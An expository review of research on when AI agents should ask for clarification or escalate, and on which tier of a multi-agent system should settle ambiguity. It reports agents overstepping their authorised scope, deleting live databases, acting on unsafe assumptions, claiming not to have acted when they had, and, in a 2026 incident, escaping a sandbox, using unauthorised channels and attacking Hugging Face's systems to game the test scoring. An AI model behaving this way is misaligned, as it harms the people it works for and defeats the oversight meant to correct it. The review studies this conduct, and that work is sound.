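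DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the accuracy figure to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 40% of cases without the figure and also 40% when told that the rule is 85% accurate, they infer that the model estimates its own accuracy at about 85%. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

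GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but for particular kinds of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. So how well it judged itself on archiving would be a poor guide to how well it judged itself on deletion.

Telling a model how bad a mistake is compared with escalating helped most when the model was also allowed to reason. The next table shows the share of cases in which each model correctly chose between acting and escalating. In these cases, a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% confident that it is right.

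| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| Extra reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 79% | 87% |

The fifth collection was a set of moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The six models tested on it escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the accuracy figure made little difference. This suggests models can recognise that a person should decide some questions, at least when the question is plainly about values. Whether to keep customers who browse but never buy is also a question about values, but to a sub-agent it looks like a database filter.

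All of these questions were clear, even when the answers were uncertain. A model asked to predict a cancellation, for example, did not have to work out what "cancellation" meant. The experiments therefore test how well models weigh an uncertainty that the researchers have presented to them, which is easier than noticing that the instruction "clean up" is ambiguous.

### Can training teach an agent to ask?

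DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the chance of error by the penalty for a mistake, and compare the result with the penalty for asking. The trained model correctly chose whether to ask in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about film preferences, a subject absent from its training.

Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic properly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a number between 75% and 85%. This does no harm when the threshold for acting is far outside that range. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a question, the threshold is 98%, and the model asks whichever number it invents. If a mistake is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and it always acts. But if a mistake is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%,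 at the edge of the range, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

The training taught the model to use a probability that someone else supplied. A company can calculate that probability for hotel bookings from thousands of past cases. The shop has no such figure for the chance that "clean up" means archive, so its sub-agent would have to make one up, like the model that made up its own number.

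Trinh and colleagues tried to train a model to notice gaps in its tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Their model, which had 32 billion parameters, trained on 120 of their tasks. It earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and earned a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks, it found more gaps, asked more accurate questions and completed more work. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming, and one trained only on programming improved at database tasks, which suggests that the training taught something more general than what to ask about one kind of task.

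This result has two limits. Every task had gaps, so the model could not learn that some instructions are complete. The reward also fixed a single trade-off between asking questions and finding gaps. Under the per-question reward alone, asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, whether the gap concerns the wording of a letter or the deletion of 4,000 accounts. Developers who wanted an agent to ask more readily about deletion would have to make the reward depend on the stakes.

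Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained smaller models on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions. Their method, CIGAsk, gives two rewards besides the one for a good answer. One depends on how useful the user's reply is. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is proportional to

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

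If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. If the agent asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the request, the difference is close to zero. The other reward covers the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it answers one without asking or asks about a clear question.

On questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. The same model without training, given a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. When trained without the reward for deciding correctly, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions, so most of the improvement in noticing ambiguity came from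 that reward.

This is good evidence that a small model can learn to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, but about 60% of the trained model's interruptions would still be unnecessary, because only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones.

The decision reward also needs labels that mark each training question as clear or ambiguous, so people have to recognise the ambiguities before the model can learn to. They can do this for questions about financial tables, but it is harder for a job like the clean-up, where people notice the second meaning of "inactive" only when they compare logins with purchases. None of the trained models has more than 32 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how much the same rewards would improve the much larger models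 that companies use as agents.

### When the question goes to another agent

Most of these tests have a single agent that asks a simulated person questions. Applying the results to a sub-agent that asks a coordinator is an inference, and several differences suggest the sub-agent would do worse.

The simulated person always has the missing facts. In HiL-Bench, the simulated person also refuses to answer questions that don't address those facts, which gives the agent a reason to try again. A coordinator may guess instead. The improvement from 44 correct briefs to 50 depended on asking someone who had the missing facts.

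The agents in HiL-Bench could also see the original request while they explored the database, so they could notice mismatches between the two. A sub-agent that sees only the coordinator's rewording can't make that comparison, so training it to ask questions will achieve little unless coordinators pass on the original request.

Splitting a job could help agents notice when a request leaves something out. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents overlook gaps in programming tasks partly because they can fall back on a plausible default from general engineering practice, while the specialised terms in a database make it slightly easier to see that something is missing. A sub-agent with a narrow task and an unfamiliar column to interpret might notice a gap that a coordinator reading the whole request would miss.

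Unnecessary questions also increase with the number of agents. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.5 questions per database task, and a little over half of them addressed a gap in the task. Ten sub-agents with similar tasks would ask about 45 questions, about 20 of them unnecessary. The coordinator could filter the questions before they reached the manager, but it would have to judge which ones mattered, and it may run on the same model as the agents that asked them.

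## Do agents stay within the discretion they are given?

An agent can exceed its discretion in two ways that look the same to an observer. Suppose the manager asks the removal sub-agent to archive inactive accounts, and it also deletes 300 duplicate accounts that she never mentioned. It may have wrongly believed she meant to include the duplicates. Or it may not have known what she wanted done with them, and deleted them because nobody had told it not to.

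A fuller instruction would prevent the misjudgement. It helps less with an agent that assumes it may do anything the instruction doesn't forbid, because no manager can list everything she doesn't want. Such an agent may want the same things as the manager, unlike the biased agent in Dessein's model, but put finishing the job ahead of staying within its authority.

Tests such as HiL-Bench, in which agents failed to ask about missing facts, mostly concern misjudgement. Other researchers have studied what agents do to the systems they work on when an instruction's limits are unclear.

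### Guessing on working systems

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 tasks around routine software work, such as deleting old branches of code, undoing releases and silencing alerts. Each task was based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task and kept everything else the same, including the one action that counted as correct. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system.

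The agents worked without human confirmation. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and recorded an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

The researchers tested three models in OpenCode, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are programs that give a model its tools. The "share of actions" column below covers only runs in which the agent acted, and the other columns cover all runs.

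| Model and program | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Oversteps as a share of actions | Asked a question instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

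DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked questions, and it had both the most correct actions and the most oversteps. Haiku acted about half as often, but its actions were no safer. If Haiku had asked only about the instructions it was likely to get wrong, I would expect its actions to be safer than DeepSeek-v4's. This is only a hint that Haiku asked about the wrong things, because the two models may differ in other ways.

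How often a model asked questions also depended on the program running it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option, and they recommend programs that do this. But the extra questions mostly replaced correct actions and silent stops, and the model overstepped in about 32% of runs in both programs. Switching programs might therefore lead to more questions without reducing wrong deletions.

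Accuracy fell most when the target was uncertain. The agents' actions were correct 68% of the time when the instruction named a unique object, but only 9% of the time at the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could fit several objects. The agents usually picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it. Vagueness about the action reduced accuracy less, from 51% to 29%.

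Even when the target was unique, 31% of agents' actions went beyond the scope of the task. Wrong guesses about the object can explain few of these, since agents changed a wrong object in only 10% of actions at that level. The overreach looks more like a failure to respect limits, although some instructions were still vague about what to do.

Under the threshold rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. These agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared system. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, stating how serious a mistake would be helped models choose when to ask. In this test, the agents had to infer the stakes from the wording, and they seem to have made little use of it. The test had only two levels of harm, and a starker contrast might have had more effect.

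The models are small or have newer successors. The benchmark accepts only one correct action per task, so it may have counted some defensible choices as oversteps. It also records only what changed, so it can't show whether an agent thought it knew the right target or knew it was guessing.

### Carrying on despite doubts

An agent's written reasoning gives some evidence on that point, although it may not fully explain why the agent acted. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a desktop computer for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Of the benchmark's 90 tasks, 30 are ambiguous or leave out details. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. Agents often chose between the folder's two scripts by name, without reading either, and deleted every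 file as a result.

Across nine models, the agents intended to act on an unsafe assumption in 74% of the ambiguous tasks and fully carried out that intention in 43%. The weakest models looked safer than they were. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, intended to act on an unsafe assumption in 77% of these tasks but fully did so in only 17%, because it was bad at using the computer.

Agents sometimes made assumptions that helped them achieve their goal. Asked to minimise a user's tax, an agent assumed that the user was a citizen with a disability. In the shop, the equivalent would be a sub-agent ticking "yes" to confirm the customer's agreement on a deletion form because the form won't go through otherwise, which I wouldn't call misunderstanding the manager.

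Shayegani and colleagues also found agents that stated an objection and then ignored it. Some described a safer alternative and carried out the risky action anyway. Others acknowledged that a goal was unsafe or impossible but went ahead on the grounds that the user had asked for it, treating the request as permission to do whatever it required.

When the researchers told agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, the rate of blindly goal-directed intentions across all 90 tasks fell from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. This general reminder contained no new facts about any task, so a lack of information can't have been the whole cause of the failures it prevented. That supports treating the agents' readiness to act and their understanding as separate problems.

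The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so the percentages don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary work. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When an agent should hold back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that is safe to carry out with a version in which a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The tasks are paired because a benchmark with only the changed versions would reward an agent that refused everything. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%.

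The benchmark has 263 pairs, and the researchers ran each of 17 models on them once. The table shows the share of pairs that some of the models got right, including results for two of the eight kinds of problem: actions that the instruction leaves ambiguous and actions with disproportionate consequences.

| Model | All pairs | Ambiguous action | High-stakes action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
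| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 53.3% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 45.7% | 39% | 36% |

On average, the models correctly carried out 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59% of those they should not have. They were no more careful with tasks that called for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file (held back correctly on 58.5%), than with those that called only for a report (61.8%). This agrees with what Ji and colleagues found about contained and shared systems, using different models and tasks.

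Some failures were worse because of the order in which agents acted. When a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A removal sub-agent could make the same mistake by deleting the accounts before reading the note telling staff to keep them until the audit was over. It could avoid this by making every check before the first irreversible step, even if it were no better at interpreting instructions.

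In some tasks, the problem became visible only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool's output had shown a sign of the problem and the agent continued. The agent may not have understood the output, so continuing was not necessarily a conscious decision in every case.

In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs that involved changing something. If the removal sub-agent made such a report, a coordinator would treat the removed accounts as still there. In another 18% of runs, the agent did not act and did not explain why, so a coordinator would have no sign that there was a question to answer.

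Models that improved at completing tasks did not always improve at holding back. Newer Claude models held back more reliably than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. This difference suggests that restraint depends on how developers train a model. Language models generated the tasks and judged the agents' replies, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each found at least 94% of them well designed.

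### What users expected

In all these tests, the researchers decided where an agent's discretion ended. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead used the user's expectations as the standard. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected. They first drew up 23 categories of failure, partly with a language model's help. A language model then found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts and assigned each to a category.

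Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of the cases and took consequential steps without asking in another 4.2%. One user complained that a human co-developer would have paused to ask. Agents asked for permission needlessly in 1.2% of cases. In 0.6%, they created unwanted sub-agents or gave sub-agents too much access. Only this last category, with just 42 cases, concerns what a coordinator may delegate.

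These shares reflect what people chose to post about, largely in forums for programmers, so they don't measure how common each failure is. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers were unrelated to the frequencies on Reddit.

The survey is more useful for showing how seriously users take these failures. On a five-point scale of seriousness, participants rated needless questions at 1.9, among the lowest scores, and bypassing a security control at 4.2, the highest. They considered acting without asking fairly serious and hard to notice. These ratings fit the threshold rule's assumption that a wrong action usually does more harm than a question, but only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and most participants were software engineers or researchers.

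Users expected agents to respect unstated limits. Colleagues can reasonably expect this of each other because they share a sense of what needs permission, but the benchmarks suggest that a manager can't yet expect it of an agent.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. Ji and colleagues cite Replit among several vendors whose agents have taken irreversible actions on live systems. They also describe a 2026 case at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The user reportedly meant the agent to work only in a test environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and backups. This case resembles the shop's problem because the user had a boundary in mind and the agent crossed it.

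The largest incident began in cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the shared channel and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring.

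At least some of the agents doubted they were allowed to do this. One described the attack in its reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal as the reason to continue. This is hard to explain as a misreading of the task.

Another agent paused when it recognised that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could draw one another into unintended behaviour, because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Pausing for approval protects the principal only if the agent checks that the approver has the authority to give it. The same weakness could affect a sub-agent that asks its coordinator about a matter only the manager can decide.

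The agents also had no acceptable way to give up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in the shared channel. The agents would have had less reason to look for a way around their limits if reporting that they couldn't do a task within those limits had counted as doing their job.

OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its released products, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one it did not plan to release. The incident shows what such agents can do under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent exceeds its instructions.

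In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI found in internal tests that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before completing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Liu and colleagues found the same tension in the model families that got better at acting and worse at holding back.

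These incidents are evidence that agents can exceed their discretion. But none of them involved a comparison between a tiered system that delegates authority and one that doesn't, so a developer can't infer from them whether sub-agents would exceed their discretion less often if they had to escalate more.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Defenders of delegation can reply that permissions enforced outside the model limit an agent even if it misjudges the manager or takes her silence as consent. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system intercept destructive commands and either block them or require confirmation.

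In July 2026, OpenAI's limits on its agents failed. The agents were unusually good at breaking into software and were working on tasks that called for it, so an ordinary company faces a smaller risk. But its limits still depend on the system that enforces them.

In the figures from Ji and colleagues, subtracting the runs that went beyond the authorised scope from all runs with an overstep leaves only 1% to 2% of runs, in which the agent changed a wrong object but stayed within scope. Ideal permissions, which would block everything out of scope, would therefore have prevented nearly all the oversteps.

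The researchers could draw such exact boundaries because they knew which object each instruction meant. If a user says "delete the old branch" and three branches fit, someone has to decide which one the user meant before writing a permission that covers only that branch. In the shop, the manager could restrict deletion to an approved list of accounts, but the list would still depend on what she, or whichever agent drew it up, took "inactive" to mean.

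Permissions also limit agents less precisely when one setting affects many things. In the benchmark, agents exceeded their scope in 60% of runs on tasks that involved deploying software or directing traffic, and in 77% of runs on tasks that involved shared infrastructure. The rates ranged from 14% to 38% on the other kinds of task, where the agent usually had to change a single object. Suppose the shop's sub-agent could remove old accounts by shortening how long the shop keeps customer data. Permission to edit that setting would let it erase far more than the accounts on its list. The developer could withhold that permission and give the sub-agent a tool that removes one listed account at a time.

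Other ambiguities, such as the selection sub-agent's choice of what "inactive" means, involve no forbidden action. The notification sub-agent needs the same permission to send letters whether they give customers 14 days' notice or 60. A series of permitted steps can also add up to a result that nobody approved.

Mittal and colleagues asked participants how they would change the way they work after each kind of failure. Participants who had experienced a failure were less likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions than those who had only imagined it, and more likely to suggest rewriting their instructions and checking the work themselves. One participant now states the boundaries of each task explicitly and reviews the actual changes, because the agent's own summary of them had proved unreliable.

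## What happens when the decision is moved between tiers

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't determine which tier should choose among the permitted options. A direct test would give the same agents the same job and change only which tier resolves the ambiguities. The closest published experiments change a related factor, such as which tier may question the user or whether a manager can send work back.

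### Who may question the user

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *MAC*, built a booking assistant with two tiers. A supervisor reads the user's request and passes it to one of five experts, which handle restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions. Only the experts can search the listings. The researchers ran 1,000 test conversations with a simulated user who had a goal but often left out details, and varied which tier they instructed to ask for them.

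| Who could ask the user | Success, average of five runs | Success, best run | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.7% | 54.5% | 6.53 |
| Experts only | 54.9% | 55.6% | 5.53 |
| Supervisor only | 55.5% | 57.1% | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4% | 62.3% | 4.86 |

The headline rise in success, from 54.5% to 62.3%, compares the best run of each system. Comparing best runs favors the system whose results vary more, and success varied about twice as much between runs when both tiers could ask as when neither could. Average success rose by 4.7 points, compared with 7.8 points between the best runs.

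That 4.7-point rise is more than four times its standard error, estimated from the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between the supervisor and the experts is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1, so we can't tell from this experiment which tier should ask if only one is allowed to.

When both the supervisor and the experts could ask questions, the supervisor asked about general ambiguities, such as a request that could fit several services or a phrase like "that place" with nothing to refer to. The experts asked about problems within their own service, such as a missing location or a restaurant name that matched nothing in the listings. In one example, a user wants a table for Friday at 8pm. The supervisor asks how many people are coming, because any booking needs a number. The restaurant expert asks about cuisine, finds three Italian restaurants with a table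 free at 8pm, and asks which one to book. The supervisor could not have asked the user to choose among those restaurants, because it can't see the listings.

In the shop, the coordinator would similarly ask whether "clean up" means archive or delete before assigning any work. The selection sub-agent would ask about standing orders after seeing them in the customer table.

Acikgoz and colleagues consider the supervisor's questions more important than the experts'. Success fell by 6.2 points when they removed the supervisor's instructions for handling vague requests, and by 2.2 points when they removed the experts' instructions for handling missing details. But the larger drop left the system at 52.2%, below the 53.7% it achieved when no agent asked questions. Losing the supervisor's questions can hardly explain a score that low by itself, so changing the prompt may have disrupted the system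 in some other way.

Asking also shortened the conversations, because the agents collected what they needed at the start. This weakens the argument that questions waste time, at least for a user who is already in the conversation. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where the person being asked is busy elsewhere, such as a manager in a meeting.

The main results come from GPT-4o, a model long since superseded. Language models also simulated the user and judged success. GPT-4o-mini gained about as much from asking, and a Qwen model gained about 7 points, so the benefit was not limited to one model.

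Every question in these tests went to the user and none to the supervisor. The results support letting lower tiers ask the user, but they don't show whether the supervisor's answers would have worked as well. *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a small module that asks questions when one agent hands work to another. These questions can recover a detail that one agent knew and didn't pass on, but if the user never gave any agent the detail, someone still has to ask her.

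### Passing cases up three tiers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, arranged agents like a medical team, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist spread over three tiers. Each agent that reviews a case rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical. It also reports its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether the case should go up. The case moves to the next tier if

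(any agent recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it) and the next tier accepts the case.

If the next tier refuses, it returns the case with feedback. At the end, a separate agent reads all the opinions and writes the assessment, so even the top tier doesn't decide alone.

Letting the upper tier refuse questions protects it from needless ones, but also lets it send back a question the lower tier can't answer. Suppose the removal sub-agent asks whether to archive or delete, and the coordinator replies "check the retention policy". If the policy doesn't cover the case, the sub-agent has to ask again or guess.

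Agents sometimes asked for a human even when they were more than 90% confident, mostly in cases they had rated as high or critical risk. This matches the threshold rule, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted about as often when a mistake would spread as when it would stay contained. The difference may be because every agent in the medical system must rate the risk before it decides, though the researchers did not test this.

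The full system scored about 3% higher on safety than versions with all the agents in a single tier. When Kim and colleagues removed tiers one at a time, safety fell most without the lowest tier and least without the highest. But the lowest tier had three agents and the highest only one, so the comparison partly reflects how many reviewers the system lost.

They also varied which tiers had the strongest models. Putting the strongest in the bottom tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting them in the top tier was less safe. The upper tier can't correct a case that never reaches it. Garicano's theory of firms, in which experts at the top handle the exceptions, might have suggested the opposite result, but it assumes that workers notice when a problem is beyond them.

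Suppose the sub-agents escalate 80% of difficult cases and get the rest wrong, and the coordinator solves 90% of those it receives. Together they solve 72% of the difficult cases. A perfect coordinator would raise this to 80%, while sub-agents that escalated every difficult case would raise it to 90%. A team that can afford only one strong model may therefore do better to use it for the sub-agents than for the coordinator.

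Kim and colleagues also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalating. Safety declined as the number of these agents grew, but less than in two other multi-agent systems. In a small test, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%.

The test cases concern whether an answer is medically safe, or which patient to treat first under a stated ethical priority. None of them depends on what someone meant by an unclear instruction. The study is good evidence that lower tiers need to recognise difficult cases, but it doesn't show that a higher tier would interpret an instruction like "clean up" any better.

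### The power to send work back

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, came closer to changing only the manager's authority. Their teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. For each laptop, one team had a manager who could order up to two revisions, and another had a manager who could only comment. Both teams used the same models in the same roles, with the same tools and worker instructions.

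The teams whose managers could only comment wrote slightly better reports than the teams whose managers could order revisions. A panel of five models gave the comment-only teams' reports 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62 for the others, and also rated them clearer. The teams whose managers could order revisions used about 50% more tokens. Their reports were not longer, but they contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

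The revisions seem to have caused the difference. First drafts from both kinds of team were indistinguishable on text measures such as hedging and vocabulary variety, and each revision a manager ordered was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. Managers may have ordered more revisions when the work was already going badly, which could explain part of that association.

The experiment changed slightly more than the managers' authority. Managers who could order revisions saw all the team's work after every step, while those who could only comment saw just the latest piece. The teams with revisions could also take up to 15 steps instead of nine. The wider view and extra steps are unlikely to have made the reports worse, but they may have affected how the managers behaved.

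Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when a manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give feedback. Their results support the claim about harm but provide no direct evidence for the claim about verification, because the researchers could automatically check only the laptops' specifications, which both kinds of team reported about equally accurately.

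Rejecting a draft is also different from deciding what an instruction means. Still, these managers resemble a coordinator given only the words "clean up", because they could tell a worker to try again but had no extra information about what a reader of the report wanted.

### Comparing whole architectures

A much larger comparison, by a team that overlaps with the medical one, covers how agents are connected. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study they revised in April 2026, tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

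- In an independent team, agents work without communicating, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work, checks what comes back and combines it.
- In a decentralised team, agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its agents can also talk among themselves.

The table gives the change in success relative to a single agent.

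| Task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Programming | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Agents that could not communicate did worst on all five tasks. Using an orchestrator worked better than debate on two tasks and worse on three, so the results give no general reason to put one in charge.

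The losses in Minecraft come from splitting work that one agent could do alone. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted it. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, and used much of its budget on messages. The calculation that a single ruling prevents clashes between sub-agents applies only when the job is worth splitting.

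In the study's best-known figures, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. These trace-level figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra computing work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave.

*Task-level* amplification, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, is the relevant measure for wrong answers. On average, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed 53.7%, almost the same as a single agent, so the 4.4 figure is not a reason to expect far fewer mistakes from a centralised team.

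Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict success from the model, the task and measures of coordination. On combinations not used to fit it, the equation explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added very little. Trace-level amplification had no detectable effect of its own on success.

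The full equation predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out combinations, but these involved the same kinds of task used to fit it. The most reliable finding was that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, extra agents tended to make results worse. Newer models exceed that rate on more tasks, which would leave fewer where adding tiers helps.

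The results of a smaller experiment in the study, on web research, were consistent with the medical results. Centralised teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator outperformed teams with the reverse in all three model families tested.

The teams in these comparisons differ in much more than which tier resolves ambiguity. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns per task and an independent team 11.4. The orchestrator also planned the work and checked the results, and any of these differences could explain why the centralised team did better. Kim and colleagues credit the checking, but it would help less with ambiguity if the orchestrator misread the task in the same way as the sub-agent. The benchmarks also have fixed standards of success, so they can't measure which tier is better at working out what a principal wanted.

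### How long an answer stays useful

Moving a decision up a tier delays it, and a correct answer may arrive too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this on 84 tasks from the benchmark that Pu and colleagues built by removing information from instructions. The agents could not ask questions. The researchers sent the missing information after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the task normally took.

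In the next table, a missing *goal* leaves it unclear what the agent should produce, and a missing *input* leaves it unclear which data to use. Each figure is the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Tasks and missing information | Complete instruction | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
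| Online tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Programming, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Programming, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the online-tool tasks, most of the harm from a missing goal occurred by the 10% point. These tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so that point came after only one or two. Gulati and colleagues explain that every later step depends on the goal, while only some steps depend on a particular source of data. An agent can also find the right data by searching, but it can't learn what the user wanted that way.

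The paper's summary states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but the results only partly support this. Late information about inputs seemed to hurt on the online-tool tasks, but it helped on the programming tasks even when it arrived 90% of the way through. Each row of the table rests on 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little.

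The researchers also ran three models through 100 sessions each across seven office tasks. The models could ask questions freely, and their instructions warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The results from the online-tool tasks suggest that those questions would have come too late to fix a wrong goal.

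All of these were single agents, but the results suggest a reason for coordinators to ask about goals even when they have less information than their sub-agents. A coordinator reads the instruction first. If it spends 15 actions planning a job that takes 100 in total, even a sub-agent that asks immediately is past the 10% point. Questions about inputs can usually wait for the sub-agent that opens the data. The supervisor and the experts in the booking assistant divided their questions in a similar way.

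However, some questions about goals, such as which of the two meanings of "inactive" to use, only come up when an agent looks at the data. The coordinator could ask the selection sub-agent to look through the customer table and report any such questions before the other sub-agents start work.

### What a direct test would change

A direct test would keep the models, tools, tasks and division of work the same and change only the rule about who settles an ambiguity. In one version of the shop's clean-up, the removal sub-agent would decide for itself whether to archive or delete. In a second it would have to ask the coordinator, and in a third, a simulated manager.

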